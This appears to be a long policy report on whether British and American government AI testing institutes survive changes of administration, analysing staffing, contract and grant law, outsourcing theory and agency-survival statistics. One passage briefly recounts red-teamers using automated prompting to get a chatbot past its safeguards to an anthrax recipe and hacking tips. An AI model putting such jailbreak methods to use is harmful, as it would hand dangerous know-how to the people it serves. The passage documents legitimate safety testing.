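# Survival of government AI testing capacity across changes of administration

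## What government AI testing capacity is and how a political change can damage it

Government AI testing capacity is a government's ability to find out what an AI model can do and how it can fail. Britain and the United States each created a team to do this in November 2023, and both teams still exist. Britain's is the AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and moved in July 2026 to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. The American team is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. It started as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards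 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) lists it as a partner under that latest name. Because the names have changed so often, this report calls the two teams "the UK institute" and "the US institute".

Neither institute rests on a statute of its own. Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, announced the UK institute on 26 October 2023. A week later, the technology secretary told a House of Lords committee that an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, was turning into "a more permanent structure" (Donelan, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). The founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), also gave the institute few powers. It would not regulate, would not be responsible for decisions to release models, and would exchange information with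 companies voluntarily.

The American institute began with an instruction from the president. In *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce presented it as a way to carry out duties that Joe Biden had given the department that week in an executive order. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it without asking Congress. By mid-2026, Congress had not given the institute a firmer legal basis. The Center for AI Policy had complained early on, in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, of a "lack of formal authorization by Congress", and the House Science Committee's draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) still only proposed to "establish" the centre in law.

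### What a test involves

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes four of the UK institute's testers trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused their plain requests, but after they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts, it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The institute's testers also needed only about six hours to get hacking tips past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. This kind of testing is called red teaming because the testers act as attackers. They pass their results to the company that made the model, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

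Some testing happens before the public can use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but held it back, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute's first year, describes a tiered testing procedure in which red teaming is the most labor-intensive part. Testers begin with automated tests. In some, the model answers questions and a second language model marks the answers against a guide written by experts in the field. In others, the model tries to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system by hacking into it. A round of these tests takes a few days to run, or one to two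 weeks with checking and reporting. If the results look worrying, testers spend another week or two working by hand, looking for new attacks and trying to get the model to show more of what it can do. For a large jump in ability, they bring in full expert red teaming, and sometimes a study that compares people using the model with people using ordinary internet search. This stage can take several weeks. The institute described the tiers as an ideal it was still working toward.

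A score from any of this is hard to interpret on its own. Testers need a baseline, meaning the score of a human or an earlier model on the same task. They also need to know that they tried hard enough, since better prompts, extra training or added software tools can all raise a model's performance, and a low score may only mean that the testers missed something. Much of the capacity therefore lies in the skill of particular people, and a government that kept the test files but lost the testers would lose much of it. Even with good testers, the institute thought the science was too young to certify any system as safe.

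### Five components, and how each can go

Testing capacity has five components: skilled staff, access to models, methods and computing, money and legal authority, and freedom to report findings. A political change can remove any one of them while the others, and the institute's name, remain.

Skilled staff are hard to recruit and easy to lose, and an institute can formally continue to exist after most of its testers have left. The UK institute pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and many of its people gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Staff with such alternatives may leave before they are dismissed. In February 2025, a month after the change of president, Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported that NIST employees, particularly those in the US institute and the office handling semiconductor subsidies,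 were "bracing for firings".

Access to models depends on the companies that make them. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, reported that in 2024 a committee of MPs found the UK institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the previous November's summit. The institute had staff and money at the time, but lacked some of the models it was supposed to test. Access later improved, and the minister Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the institute had tested over 30 models, though still "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in British AI safety, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge that the institute's access-based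 way of working "has been under threat". A company that shares models voluntarily can stop when a new government seems not to care, even if no minister has made a formal decision.

Methods and computing cover the test sets, marking guides, baselines and software, and the machines to run them on. Some of this would survive an institute's closure. For example, the UK institute published Inspect, the framework in which it writes its tests, as open-source software. But its plans for how an attack might unfold often draw on highly sensitive information about methods and culprits, so they can't be preserved by publishing them. Methods also need regular updating. The institute periodically re-ran its tests on publicly available systems to keep its baselines current, and a team that stopped for a year would have only outdated baselines to compare new models with.

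On money, the gap between the two countries is wide. The US institute has about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*: $10 million from Congress and the rest from a $10 million loan spread over two years. Transformer, a news outlet covering AI policy, puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times that and its staff at more than three times the American number. (The New York Times gives £360 million for the British side, but that evidently spans several years, so the ratio is the better guide.)

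US law also separates authorization, an act that permits a body to exist and spend, from appropriation, the act, usually yearly, that supplies the money. The US institute has had appropriations without an authorization of its own. The UK institute also lacks statutory powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether ministers planned to introduce them, the minister Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that regulators should handle most AI systems at the point of use, and announced no such powers.

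The clearest case of losing freedom to report came in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials told the US institute to pause its public reports on models. The institute was to keep testing and share results inside government. From the outside, its staff and its relations with the companies appeared unaffected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected within weeks. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asks the White House to let the institute publish where possible, on the ground that open findings help researchers elsewhere. The pause was either partial or temporary, because NIST has since listed an assessment of a Chinese model that came out in August.

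Secrecy is not always political damage, though. The UK institute keeps much of its research private too, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies, and it is reasonable to withhold something like a recipe for anthrax. Whether secrecy is damage depends on who decided to withhold the finding and whether it still reached somebody who could act on it. An institute that stops publishing also becomes harder to judge on the other four components, because outsiders rely heavily on its reports.

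Besides causing outright loss, a political change can reorient a testing body, so that it continues but tests for different things or serves different people. A new name is a poor measure of reorientation. Carvao (2025) read the 2025 renaming of the American institute as a turn from long-term risk towards innovation and speed. The British minister who renamed the UK institute told MPs that the new title reflected priorities its team had "always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). Both readings need to be checked against what the institutes tested afterwards.

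### Where a government can hold the expertise

The simplest arrangement is an in-house team of testers employed by the government. The main argument for it, given in DSIT's founding paper, is that tests bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. In-house testers can also explain their results in meetings. The drawback is that they receive civil service pay and work for whoever wins office.

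Under a contract, a government buys testing or related work from an outside body, such as a company, a university or a non-profit. A grant gives the outside body public money for work that it proposes and directs. In both cases, the people doing the work may keep their jobs when the government changes if someone else will pay them. The rules for dismissing employees differ from those for cancelling contracts and grants, and a new government can use some of these rules faster than others.

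The United States also has federally funded research and development centres. A federal agency sponsors each centre, and a university, non-profit or company runs it under a long-term contract. The scientists work for the contractor, but mainly on the government's problems. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, is one such centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one for AI under the Department of Commerce, arguing that no existing federal institution has enough flexibility, scale and technical depth. The new centre would build on the US institute's expertise. Because it is only a proposal, it has no record to judge.

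The agreements that the US institute has signed with companies such as Google and Microsoft give it access to test their models, but the expertise stays in-house, so they are not outside contracts in this sense. Expertise can also remain in a country after the government loses access to it. If a ministry cancels a contract and the testers all find work at an AI company the next month, the country has lost no knowledge, but the government can no longer count on them to answer its questions.

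### Three kinds of political turnover

A change of governing party is the obvious danger, because the incoming side may see an institute as its opponents' project. Britain went from Conservative to Labour in July 2024, and the United States from Biden to Donald Trump in January 2025. The US institute was vulnerable to this because its founding announcement had Biden's name in the title. It survived, but with a new name and mission statement, as MeriTalk noted.

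Ministers and leaders can also change while the same party stays in power. In July 2026 Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister and broke up DSIT, which had housed the UK institute since its founding. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* records the institute's transfer to the Cabinet Office. All eight ministers there were new, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation*. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that a reorganisation takes twelve months, which is "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models". The government replied that AI would now have a dedicated minister attending Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Moving an institute closer to the prime minister may well raise its standing,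 but it also makes the institute more exposed to the next prime minister's first reshuffle.

A change of policy under the same leader is the easiest kind of political change to miss. The Trump administration began by removing Biden-era rules on safety reviews, but later moved towards intervention. By June 2026 it had asked OpenAI to restrict a new model to users the government approved, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*, and Trump had signed an order setting up nominally voluntary reviews. The pause on the US institute's public reports came in this period, about seventeen months after the change of party, so anyone who had checked on the institute only at elections would have concluded that it had survived.

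### What the evidence can and cannot show

Legal rules show which moves a new government can make in a week and which need notice, a hearing or an act of Congress, but not whether it will make them. Theories about why politicians build agencies to last help only partly with that question, because they explain motives. Statistical studies cover more agencies over longer periods, so they can show whether a feature such as a founding statute is associated with a longer life on average. But agencies with statutes may have had more political support to begin with, and a study that records only whether an agency exists would have counted the US institute as surviving throughout June 2026.

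Case histories of the two institutes can trace each component through each change, which the statistics cannot. Their weakness is sourcing, since much of the American story for 2026 relies on anonymous officials, and a White House spokeswoman responded to the Journal's report on the publishing pause by referring to a "whole-of-government effort". Other technical programmes add cases with longer histories, though few of them depend on private companies to lend them what they study. Bills and proposals are good evidence of what legislators and experts think is fragile, but they are not evidence that a remedy works until it has become law and a hostile government has then taken office.

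There are also very few cases, and no single one can prove a general rule. Since November 2023, the two institutes have gone through two changes of governing party and one change of prime minister within a party. The institutes differ in size, funding and constitutional setting. If one fares better than the other, any of these differences could explain it, and there will be no clean way to tell which.

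## How employment, contract and grant rules expose testing teams

A new US administration can dismiss a tester hired less than a year earlier within days. Dismissing one with three years in the post takes longer, unless the administration abolishes the post or changes its legal category. Contractors and grantees don't gain this protection over time. How long they can keep working depends on the termination clause in their contract or grant and the date its funding ends.

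### Staff on the federal payroll

Most new federal employees serve a year's probation, and many of those hired outside the ordinary competitive system wait two years for full protection. Until then, an agency can dismiss them with short written notice, and they have few grounds for appeal. In April 2025, Trump reversed the default by ordering that probationary appointments end unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the employee would serve the public interest. An administration can therefore lose its newest testers by not certifying them. A young institute is badly exposed because almost all its staff are new. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) discusses a reported plan to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST.

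Agencies can also hire for a fixed term, usually between one and four years. When the term ends, the agency can let the appointment expire without giving a reason, and the employee cannot appeal. Term posts suit people who want to spend two years in government and then go back to a lab. However, part of the team will leave under any incoming administration unless it acts to keep them.

Before dismissing a permanent employee who has finished probation, an agency must give 30 days' written notice with reasons, hear the employee's reply and issue a written decision. If the employee appeals, the agency must show the Merit Systems Protection Board, which adjudicates federal personnel disputes, that the dismissal was for misconduct, poor performance or some other cause connected with the work. Disagreement about what the employee tests for is not such a cause. But these rules don't protect the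 testing itself. An agency can usually reassign employees to other duties at the same grade and pay without any of these steps, so it could disband a testing team without dismissing anyone.

An agency can lay off employees without individual cause, through what federal law calls a reduction in force. It gives an organisational reason, such as a reorganisation or a shortage of funds. It decides which unit's employees will compete for the remaining jobs, ranks them by type of appointment, military service, length of service and performance, and normally gives those at the bottom 60 days' notice. Testers would tend to rank low, since few have been in government for long. The ranking hardly matters if the agency abolishes the whole unit. In July 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration go ahead with plans for layoffs across the government while lawsuits by unions and others continued.

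The newest way to remove job protection is to reclassify the post. In October 2020 Trump created Schedule F, a category for career posts that influence policy, whose holders would lose most job protections. Biden revoked it, and Trump revived it in January 2025 as Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, issued the final rule in February 2026. People whose posts move into the schedule lose the notice procedure and the right to appeal. They also lose the right to take claims of whistleblower retaliation to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent watchdog. Each agency will hear those claims itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*. A tester punished for objecting that superiors had buried a result would have to complain to the agency those superiors work for, so the rule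 affects testers' freedom to report findings as well as their job security.

An agency head starts a transfer by petitioning the director of the personnel agency, with a written explanation. The director makes a recommendation, and the president decides by executive order. Because the president makes the final decision, reclassified employees may find it harder to sue. People usually challenge arbitrary government decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) notes that, on current case law, the president is not an "agency" under that act.

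Trump signed the first such order on 3 June 2026. McKenzie (2026), in *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*, put the number of workers affected at about 8,000, far below the personnel agency's first estimate of 50,000. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the civil service, counts Commerce among the five departments with the most reclassifications. Within Commerce, however, the order, published in the Federal Register as *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), lists only three job titles at NIST. All three are policy adviser roles, not scientists or engineers, so the institute's testers seem to have kept their protections.

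That could change without a new rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration reads "policy-influencing" to include "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" non-public policy proposals, which testers do when they comment on draft guidance. Wagner (2026) reports in *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* that by August agencies had begun advertising vacancies as Schedule Policy/Career or as planned for it. According to McKenzie, the personnel agency responds that the rule forbids loyalty tests and that agencies cannot use the schedule for mass layoffs. Opponents have sued, arguing in Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed three weeks after the order, that the scheme strips career staff of protections that Congress mandated. A court could strike it down, or a later president could revoke it, as Biden did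 with its predecessor.

### Contracts

Nearly every federal contract contains a clause that lets the government end it "for convenience", even if the contractor is not at fault. A contracting officer decides that ending the work is in the government's interest and sends a notice, which can take effect the same day. The contractor stops work, cancels its own subcontracts and submits a claim. The government then pays for the work done, reasonable costs of winding up and usually some profit on the completed part, but not the profit the contractor expected on the rest. To challenge the decision itself, a contractor generally has to prove bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion, and courts seldom find either.

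The settlement covers a testing team's past salaries but not its future ones, so the team breaks up unless its employer has another customer.

An administration that is willing to wait may not need the termination clause. Service contracts often run for one base year followed by several option years, and only the government can exercise the options. A five-year testing contract of this kind is a one-year contract that the government must choose to extend four times. If it lets an option date pass, the contract ends with no settlement and almost nothing to dispute.

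### Grants

Grants used to be somewhat harder to cancel. The regulation 2 CFR 200.340 lets an agency end an award, to the extent the law permits, if it "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". But the award's terms also had to include that power, and many did not. In August 2025 Trump ordered agencies to add it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Grant Slam* (2025) interprets the order as, in effect, an admission that most existing agreements did not let the administration end them over changed priorities.

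The order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Federal Register, 2025), involves political appointees at several points in a grant's life. An appointee or designee approves the call for applications and discusses proposed awards before the agency issues them. Peer reviewers may advise, but the appointee must not "routinely defer" to them. An appointee then checks each award every year for consistency with agency priorities. Agencies must also write termination for convenience into all new discretionary grants (those an agency chooses to award, rather than those set by a formula or entitlement). They must add it to existing grants where the law allows, including whenever they amend an award, so a grantee that accepts an amendment to an older, well-protected grant may lose that protection. The order also asks agencies, where practicable, to authorise each withdrawal of general grant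 funds for a specific project, which lets them delay payments without terminating the grant.

The Department of Commerce's *Financial Assistance General Terms and Conditions* (2025) allows the department to end an award whenever it determines that doing so is in its own interest. The exceptions include awards under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. A NIST grant to a university for testing language models would not ordinarily qualify for an exception, so the department could end it when priorities changed.

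A government-wide version is pending. In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, and 41 other agencies proposed widening the termination power in the regulation itself and adding a power to suspend awards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The law firm Wiley notes in *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion* that the drafters deliberately modelled the termination power on the convenience clause in federal contracts. If the rule takes effect, the main legal difference between cancelling a contract and cancelling a grant will largely disappear.

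Congress has blocked the rule, but only until 11 December 2026, when a temporary spending law expires. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) attributes the block partly to objections from scientists, police officials and local governments. According to the advocacy page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, none of the proposed funding bills would renew the block. The American Institute of Biological Sciences' appeal *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* warns that some agencies are writing parts of the proposal into their own policies anyway. The rule would change less for a NIST grantee than it might seem, because Commerce's terms already contain the termination power. The explicit power to suspend would be the bigger change.

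Grantees can sue, but the Supreme Court has made it harder for them to get a grant back. In April 2025, in Department of Education v. California, a majority sided with the government early in a dispute over teacher-training grants. It reasoned that an order to keep paying a grant enforces a contract, and that such a claim probably belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States. In August, in National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association, a divided Court applied the same reasoning to cancelled research grants, but left a challenge to the agency's underlying guidance in the district court. Both were emergency orders, not final judgments, but their practical effect is large because the Court of Federal Claims can award money but generally can't order an agency to restore a grant. A grantee may have to sue in two courts, and may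 win damages only long after its testers have taken other jobs.

Under the formal rules, the best-protected American testers are permanent employees who have completed probation and whose posts are not classed as policy-influencing. An institute founded in 2023 is likely to have few such employees when the administration changes.

### The British rules

Britain has no equivalent of Schedule Policy/Career, and by convention ministers do not dismiss individual civil servants. A 2010 statute requires departments to recruit on merit through fair and open competition, so an incoming government cannot fill the posts with its supporters. Like other employees, civil servants currently need two years' service to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 shortens this to six months from January 2027. Letting a fixed-term contract lapse counts as a dismissal in British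 law, so the employee has more grounds to challenge it than an American on a term appointment. An employer that plans 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days must start consulting at least 30 days before the first takes effect, or 45 days if it plans 100 or more.

Contract and grant funding is much less secure. Under standard contracts, the government can commonly end the work with notice and without giving a reason, and its model grant agreement has a similar provision. A grantee can ask a court to review whether ending the grant was lawful, but not whether it was a good decision.

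Since the UK institute has no statute of its own, ministers could close it by an administrative decision and offer its staff other civil service work. That would respect their employment rights, but few would probably stay, because AI companies pay more.

### Economic arguments about what to outsource

Cancellation rules determine how quickly each arrangement can end. Economists have a well-developed theory about the separate question of whether a government should employ its own testers.

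*The Proper Scope of Government* (Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, 1997), which uses prisons as its main example, assumes that no contract can specify everything that matters about quality. Whoever runs the service can therefore put effort into cutting costs, which also does some harm to quality, and into finding improvements. The paper also assumes that a contractor can make any change the contract does not forbid, while a public manager needs the government's approval. So the contractor keeps all the savings from cutting costs, but has to bargain with the government for payment for an improvement. The manager has to bargain over both, and is in a weak position because the government can replace the manager and still keep much of the idea.

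Let e be effort at cutting costs and i effort at improvement, each unit of effort costing 1. Cost-cutting saves c(e) and does damage b(e), and improvements are worth β(i). The best outcome for society is where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1, with the prime meaning the gain or damage from a little more effort. A contractor who splits the value of improvements equally with the government stops at c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1. It cuts costs too much because it ignores the damage, and improves too little because it receives only half the value. A public manager receives only λ/2 of any net gain, where λ is the share, between 0 and 1, that the government would lose if it replaced the manager. The manager stops at (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1, and so does too little of both. In-house provision is therefore better where hidden cost-cutting would do great damage and improvements matter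 little.

AI testing fits only half of that description. Hidden cost-cutting is a serious danger in red teaming, because a buyer who receives a reassuring score can't easily tell whether the model was safe or the testers did too little. But improvements also matter a great deal, because the field has to replace its methods every few months. The theory seems to favour in-house staff for expert attacks on models and outside researchers for inventing new tests. Fixed automated tests could go to either, because a contract can describe them quite fully.

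The model leaves out governments that want less of the service. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny do consider self-interested politicians, but only those who take bribes from contractors or hand out public jobs. This omission matters because a hostile administration could use the same control that stopped testers from cutting corners to stop them from testing or publishing.

Oliver Williamson reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning in *Public and Private Bureaucracies* (1999). He argued that every way of organising work has faults, so we should compare only arrangements that could really exist. Some government work, with foreign affairs the leading example, needs what he called probity, roughly loyalty and honesty towards the government and its mission. Strong financial incentives tempt people to neglect probity, while modest pay, close administrative control and secure jobs encourage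 it. He therefore considered a public bureau the least bad way to organise such work, even though it looks inefficient compared with a firm.

Testing that draws on secret intelligence about weapons plausibly belongs in this class. But the argument depends on job security, which a tester on probation or a two-year term does not have. A government that removes job security keeps the low pay and the controls but loses much of their intended benefit. Loyalty is also ambiguous, because staff who obey an instruction to stop publishing are loyal to the administration in office, while the public may still lose what it needed from them.

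Terry Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) argues that a group in power designs agencies knowing that its opponents may win the next election and inherit them. It therefore has reason to constrain its successors with detailed statutes, fixed terms for leaders, protected staff or independence from the president, even if these make the agency clumsier. Opponents meanwhile bargain for rules of their own, some of which they design to make the agency fail. On this account, the founders of both AI institutes took a risk by choosing speed over protection and leaving statutes for later.

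One objection to insulating an agency is that voters are entitled to change policy, and protecting an agency from its opponents also makes it harder to reform. A statute listing the model risks that worried people in 2023, for example, would now be outdated. In practice, a law can keep an institute open and name its duties, but it can't by itself make good testers stay, and companies can still refuse to provide models unless the law compels them to. Moe's theory explains why politicians would try to insulate an agency, but it gives much weaker grounds for expecting the agency's expertise to survive.

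### Thirty specialists on three budgets

To compare the arrangements, suppose that a country has 30 specialists in testing AI models (all numbers here are invented). Fourteen work in-house, 8 work outside on government contracts or grants, and 8 work outside on other money, such as philanthropy. After an election, the budget for in-house staff and the budget for contracts and grants each have a 20% chance of being cut. If a budget is cut, the country loses all the specialists it funds. The other money is safe.

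The expected number of survivors is 8 + 0.8 × 22, or 25.6. It is the same whether the government makes one decision covering both lines or two independent ones, but the range of outcomes is very different between the two cases.

| Lines cut | Specialists left | Chance with one decision | Chance with two independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 80% | 64% |
| Outside line only | 22 | 0% | 16% |
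| In-house line only | 16 | 0% | 16% |
| Both | 8 | 20% | 4% |

If all 30 testers are on a single government funding line, the expected number who remain falls to 24, and the chance of losing everyone is 20%. These figures are the same whether the testers are civil servants or work for a contractor. The mixed case does better because its funding decisions are separate, so more than one person has to decide against testing before most of the testers go, and nobody in government decides about the last eight.

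Splitting a team between two independent decisions makes losing the whole team less likely, but it raises the chance of losing somebody from 20% to 36%. If a useful team needs at least 15 people, separation cuts the risk of falling short from 20% to 4%. If it needs 25, separation raises that risk from 20% to 36%, so splitting a team that is barely big enough is a bad idea.

The two cuts are also unlikely to be independent. The same president appoints the people who control both funding lines, and since August 2025 political appointees have reviewed grants as well as running agencies. If ρ is the correlation between the two cuts and p the chance of each, the chance that both happen is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 20% and ρ at 0.5, that is 12%, three times the figure for independent cuts. Money from another department would help a little, and money from another country, a foundation or a company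 would help more, though none of it is really safe. If the private line also had a 20% chance of disappearing, the expected number of staff remaining would be 24, no more than if everyone were on one government line.

Assuming equal risks is another simplification. Permanent staff past probation may be safer than grantees, while an institute full of new recruits may be less safe. Some people who lose government jobs also stay in the field. If an outside group hires half of the dismissed testers, the country keeps their skill, but the government may have to pay to use it.

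The weakest assumption is that outside testers can keep doing the same work if the government cuts the in-house team. Some outside groups have their own agreements with companies to test models before release. But suppose the 16 outsiders see unreleased models only through the in-house team. If that team is cut, nobody can test an unreleased model, even those who still have jobs. With independent decisions, the expected number of people able to test unreleased models is 0.64 × 30 + 0.16 × 22, or about 22.7. This is lower than the 24 expected from putting everyone in-house on one line, and the chance of having nobody is 20% either way. The eight privately funded testers would keep their jobs and could test new models once they were public.

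## Statistical studies of agency survival and staff turnover

The thirty-specialist example used an invented 20% chance of a cut, but political scientists have measured how often US agencies close. About 4% of agencies created after the Second World War closed in an average year, and the risk rose steeply when a president from the other party took office. Before 2025, most career civil servants stayed through a change of president, though senior ones left somewhat faster than usual.

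### How often agencies die

Herbert Kaufman made the first serious count of surviving agencies in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Of the 175 organisations he identified in the main executive departments as of 1923, all but 27 still existed in 1973, a loss of roughly 0.3% a year. He concluded that government organisations were very durable, if not quite immortal.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) used the government's official manual, which has an appendix of abolished bodies, to trace 426 agencies that the United States created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them, or 59%, had closed (the article prints 62%, apparently a slip). Dividing the 251 closures by the 6,550 agency-years in the data gives 3.8% a year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate.

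Much of the gap comes from differences in which agencies each study covered. An agency created in 1935 and abolished in 1950 appears in neither of Kaufman's snapshots. The organisations on his 1923 list had also already survived their early years, and all of them sat inside cabinet departments, which may protect their bureaus. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so his data include short-lived ones. But his postwar list may exaggerate the risk to older agencies, which were more likely to have been created by statute.

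The two authors also disagreed about when an agency counts as terminated. In 1994 Republicans promised to abolish three science agencies in the Interior Department, and they abolished two after winning Congress. The Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service stopped being a separate agency, but most of its people and work moved to the US Geological Survey, the third agency, which survived. A list of closures would include both abolished agencies, although most of the National Biological Service's expertise stayed in government.

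Kaufman could still count a bureau that had moved or changed its name as alive if it remained recognisable. Lewis also did not count a renaming or the transfer of a whole agency as a death, but he did count an agency as dead if its name, location and function all changed, even if its staff carried on. Mergers therefore produce many deaths in his data. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, for example, four older law enforcement agencies counted as dead.

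Under Lewis's rule for terminations, both AI institutes have survived. The UK institute moved intact from one department to another. The US institute has changed its name twice and its mission at least once, but it has never left NIST. Lewis used a looser rule for identifying new agencies, under which a new name and different functions were enough. CAISI could therefore arguably be counted as a new agency from June 2025, even though its predecessor would not be counted as terminated. A few such cases hardly matter in a sample of hundreds, but with only two institutes, the coding rule would determine the result.

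### What raises the risk

These studies measure risk with a hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency closes in a given period if it has lasted until then. Suppose a government founds 100 agencies, closes 5 in their first year and closes 10 in their second. The hazard is 5% in the first year. In the second it is 10 out of the 95 that were left, or about 10.5%. For very short periods the definition is

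h(t) = lim(Δt→0) Pr(closes between t and t + Δt, given that it is open at t) / Δt

where t is the agency's age. Agencies that were still open when the data ended can be included for the years they had lasted, without anybody guessing when they will close.

Lewis used a Cox model, which estimates how much each circumstance multiplies the hazard without assuming how the hazard changes with age. The table gives the main coefficients as multipliers.

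| Circumstance | Hazard multiplied by |
|---|---|
| President from a different party than at the founding | 1.7 |
| Same party holds the presidency and Congress | 2.0 |
| Republican president | 1.5 |
| Founded by statute | 0.5 |
| Own line in the budget | 0.9 (no clear effect) |

Agencies faced the highest hazard of termination when they were founded under one party's full control and later came under the other party's full control. Lewis estimates that this combination more than tripled the hazard.

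The US institute avoided that combination because Republicans already held the House when Biden's administration founded it, but in January 2025 it went from a Democratic president and a divided government to a Republican president and a Republican Congress. Multiplying the first three rows of the table gives a hazard about 4.8 times as high. An assumed closure risk of 3% a year under Biden would therefore have risen to about 14%. Even on fairly pessimistic assumptions, the institute was more likely than not to survive the first year of Trump's second term, so its survival is weak evidence that anything protected it.

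This calculation goes beyond what Lewis's data cover. They exclude research institutions and any office too small to be listed in the government manual, and the US institute is a small office in a research agency. A small unit may be easier to close, because its parent can absorb it without formally abolishing it. But it may also be easier to overlook, and a parent as old as NIST gives it a legal home and a budget to draw on.

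The finding about statutes is the most useful one for designing an institute, and it fits Moe's account of why founders insulate agencies. But it is only a correlation, since agencies with statutes may have had more political support to begin with. A statute also gives little protection against Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, had its own statute, and Republicans closed it in 1995, soon after they took control of Congress.

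### The dangerous early years

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used a cleaned-up version of the same data to study how an agency's risk of closing changes with age. They dropped temporary agencies and some misclassified ones, leaving 398 agencies, 227 of which had closed. In an older theory, agencies are weakest at birth and get safer as they gain allies. In theories of agency design, the risk rises with age because founders protect a new agency well and that protection weakens as their coalition breaks up.

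The data fit neither very well. The hazard started low, peaked at around year five and then fell unevenly. Carpenter and Lewis's explanation is that politicians learn about a new agency only occasionally, usually from a scandal or a failure, and that closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo. Politicians therefore close one only when the evidence against it outweighs both the cost of closure and the value of waiting to learn more. After some years the worst agencies are gone, and those that remain are less likely to be closed.

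The fall in risk after the peak is better established than the rise before it. When Carpenter and Lewis estimated the risk for each year separately, they could not statistically distinguish year two from year five, and the difference between years one and five was significant only at about the 10% level. Both AI institutes turned three in November 2026, which puts them in the high-risk period whether or not risk rises before the peak.

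In the 2004 paper, agencies founded by departmental order, probably the closest category to the US institute, had about twice the hazard of those founded by statute. Surprisingly, agencies were safer when the budget deficit was large. The paper's explanation is that closing an agency costs money at first, in severance pay and in deals to win over its defenders, while the savings come later or never. The effect was weaker, and insignificant in one model, when the analysis accounted for the number of new agencies created each year.

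Carpenter and Lewis counted only formal closures. They acknowledged that a government can effectively end an agency by severely underfunding it, but thought this was rare and often a step towards closure. This omission is serious for a testing institute, which could lose its best testers and still count as surviving.

Britain's executive agencies are semi-separate bodies that run services for departments. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Meeting performance targets gave agencies no measurable protection, but having income from outside the departmental budget gave some. The UK institute is not an executive agency, but the pattern is still a reason to watch new ministers as well as new governing parties, and to doubt that good test results alone will protect an institute.

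### Programmes inside agencies

An agency can stay open while one of its programmes ends, and outside testers usually depend on a programme. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked the federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003, and distinguished those that ended from those that were restructured. Both outcomes were common, and programmes' funding also changed a good deal. A programme was more likely to be ended, restructured or cut when the sitting Congress had a very different party make-up from the one that enacted it.

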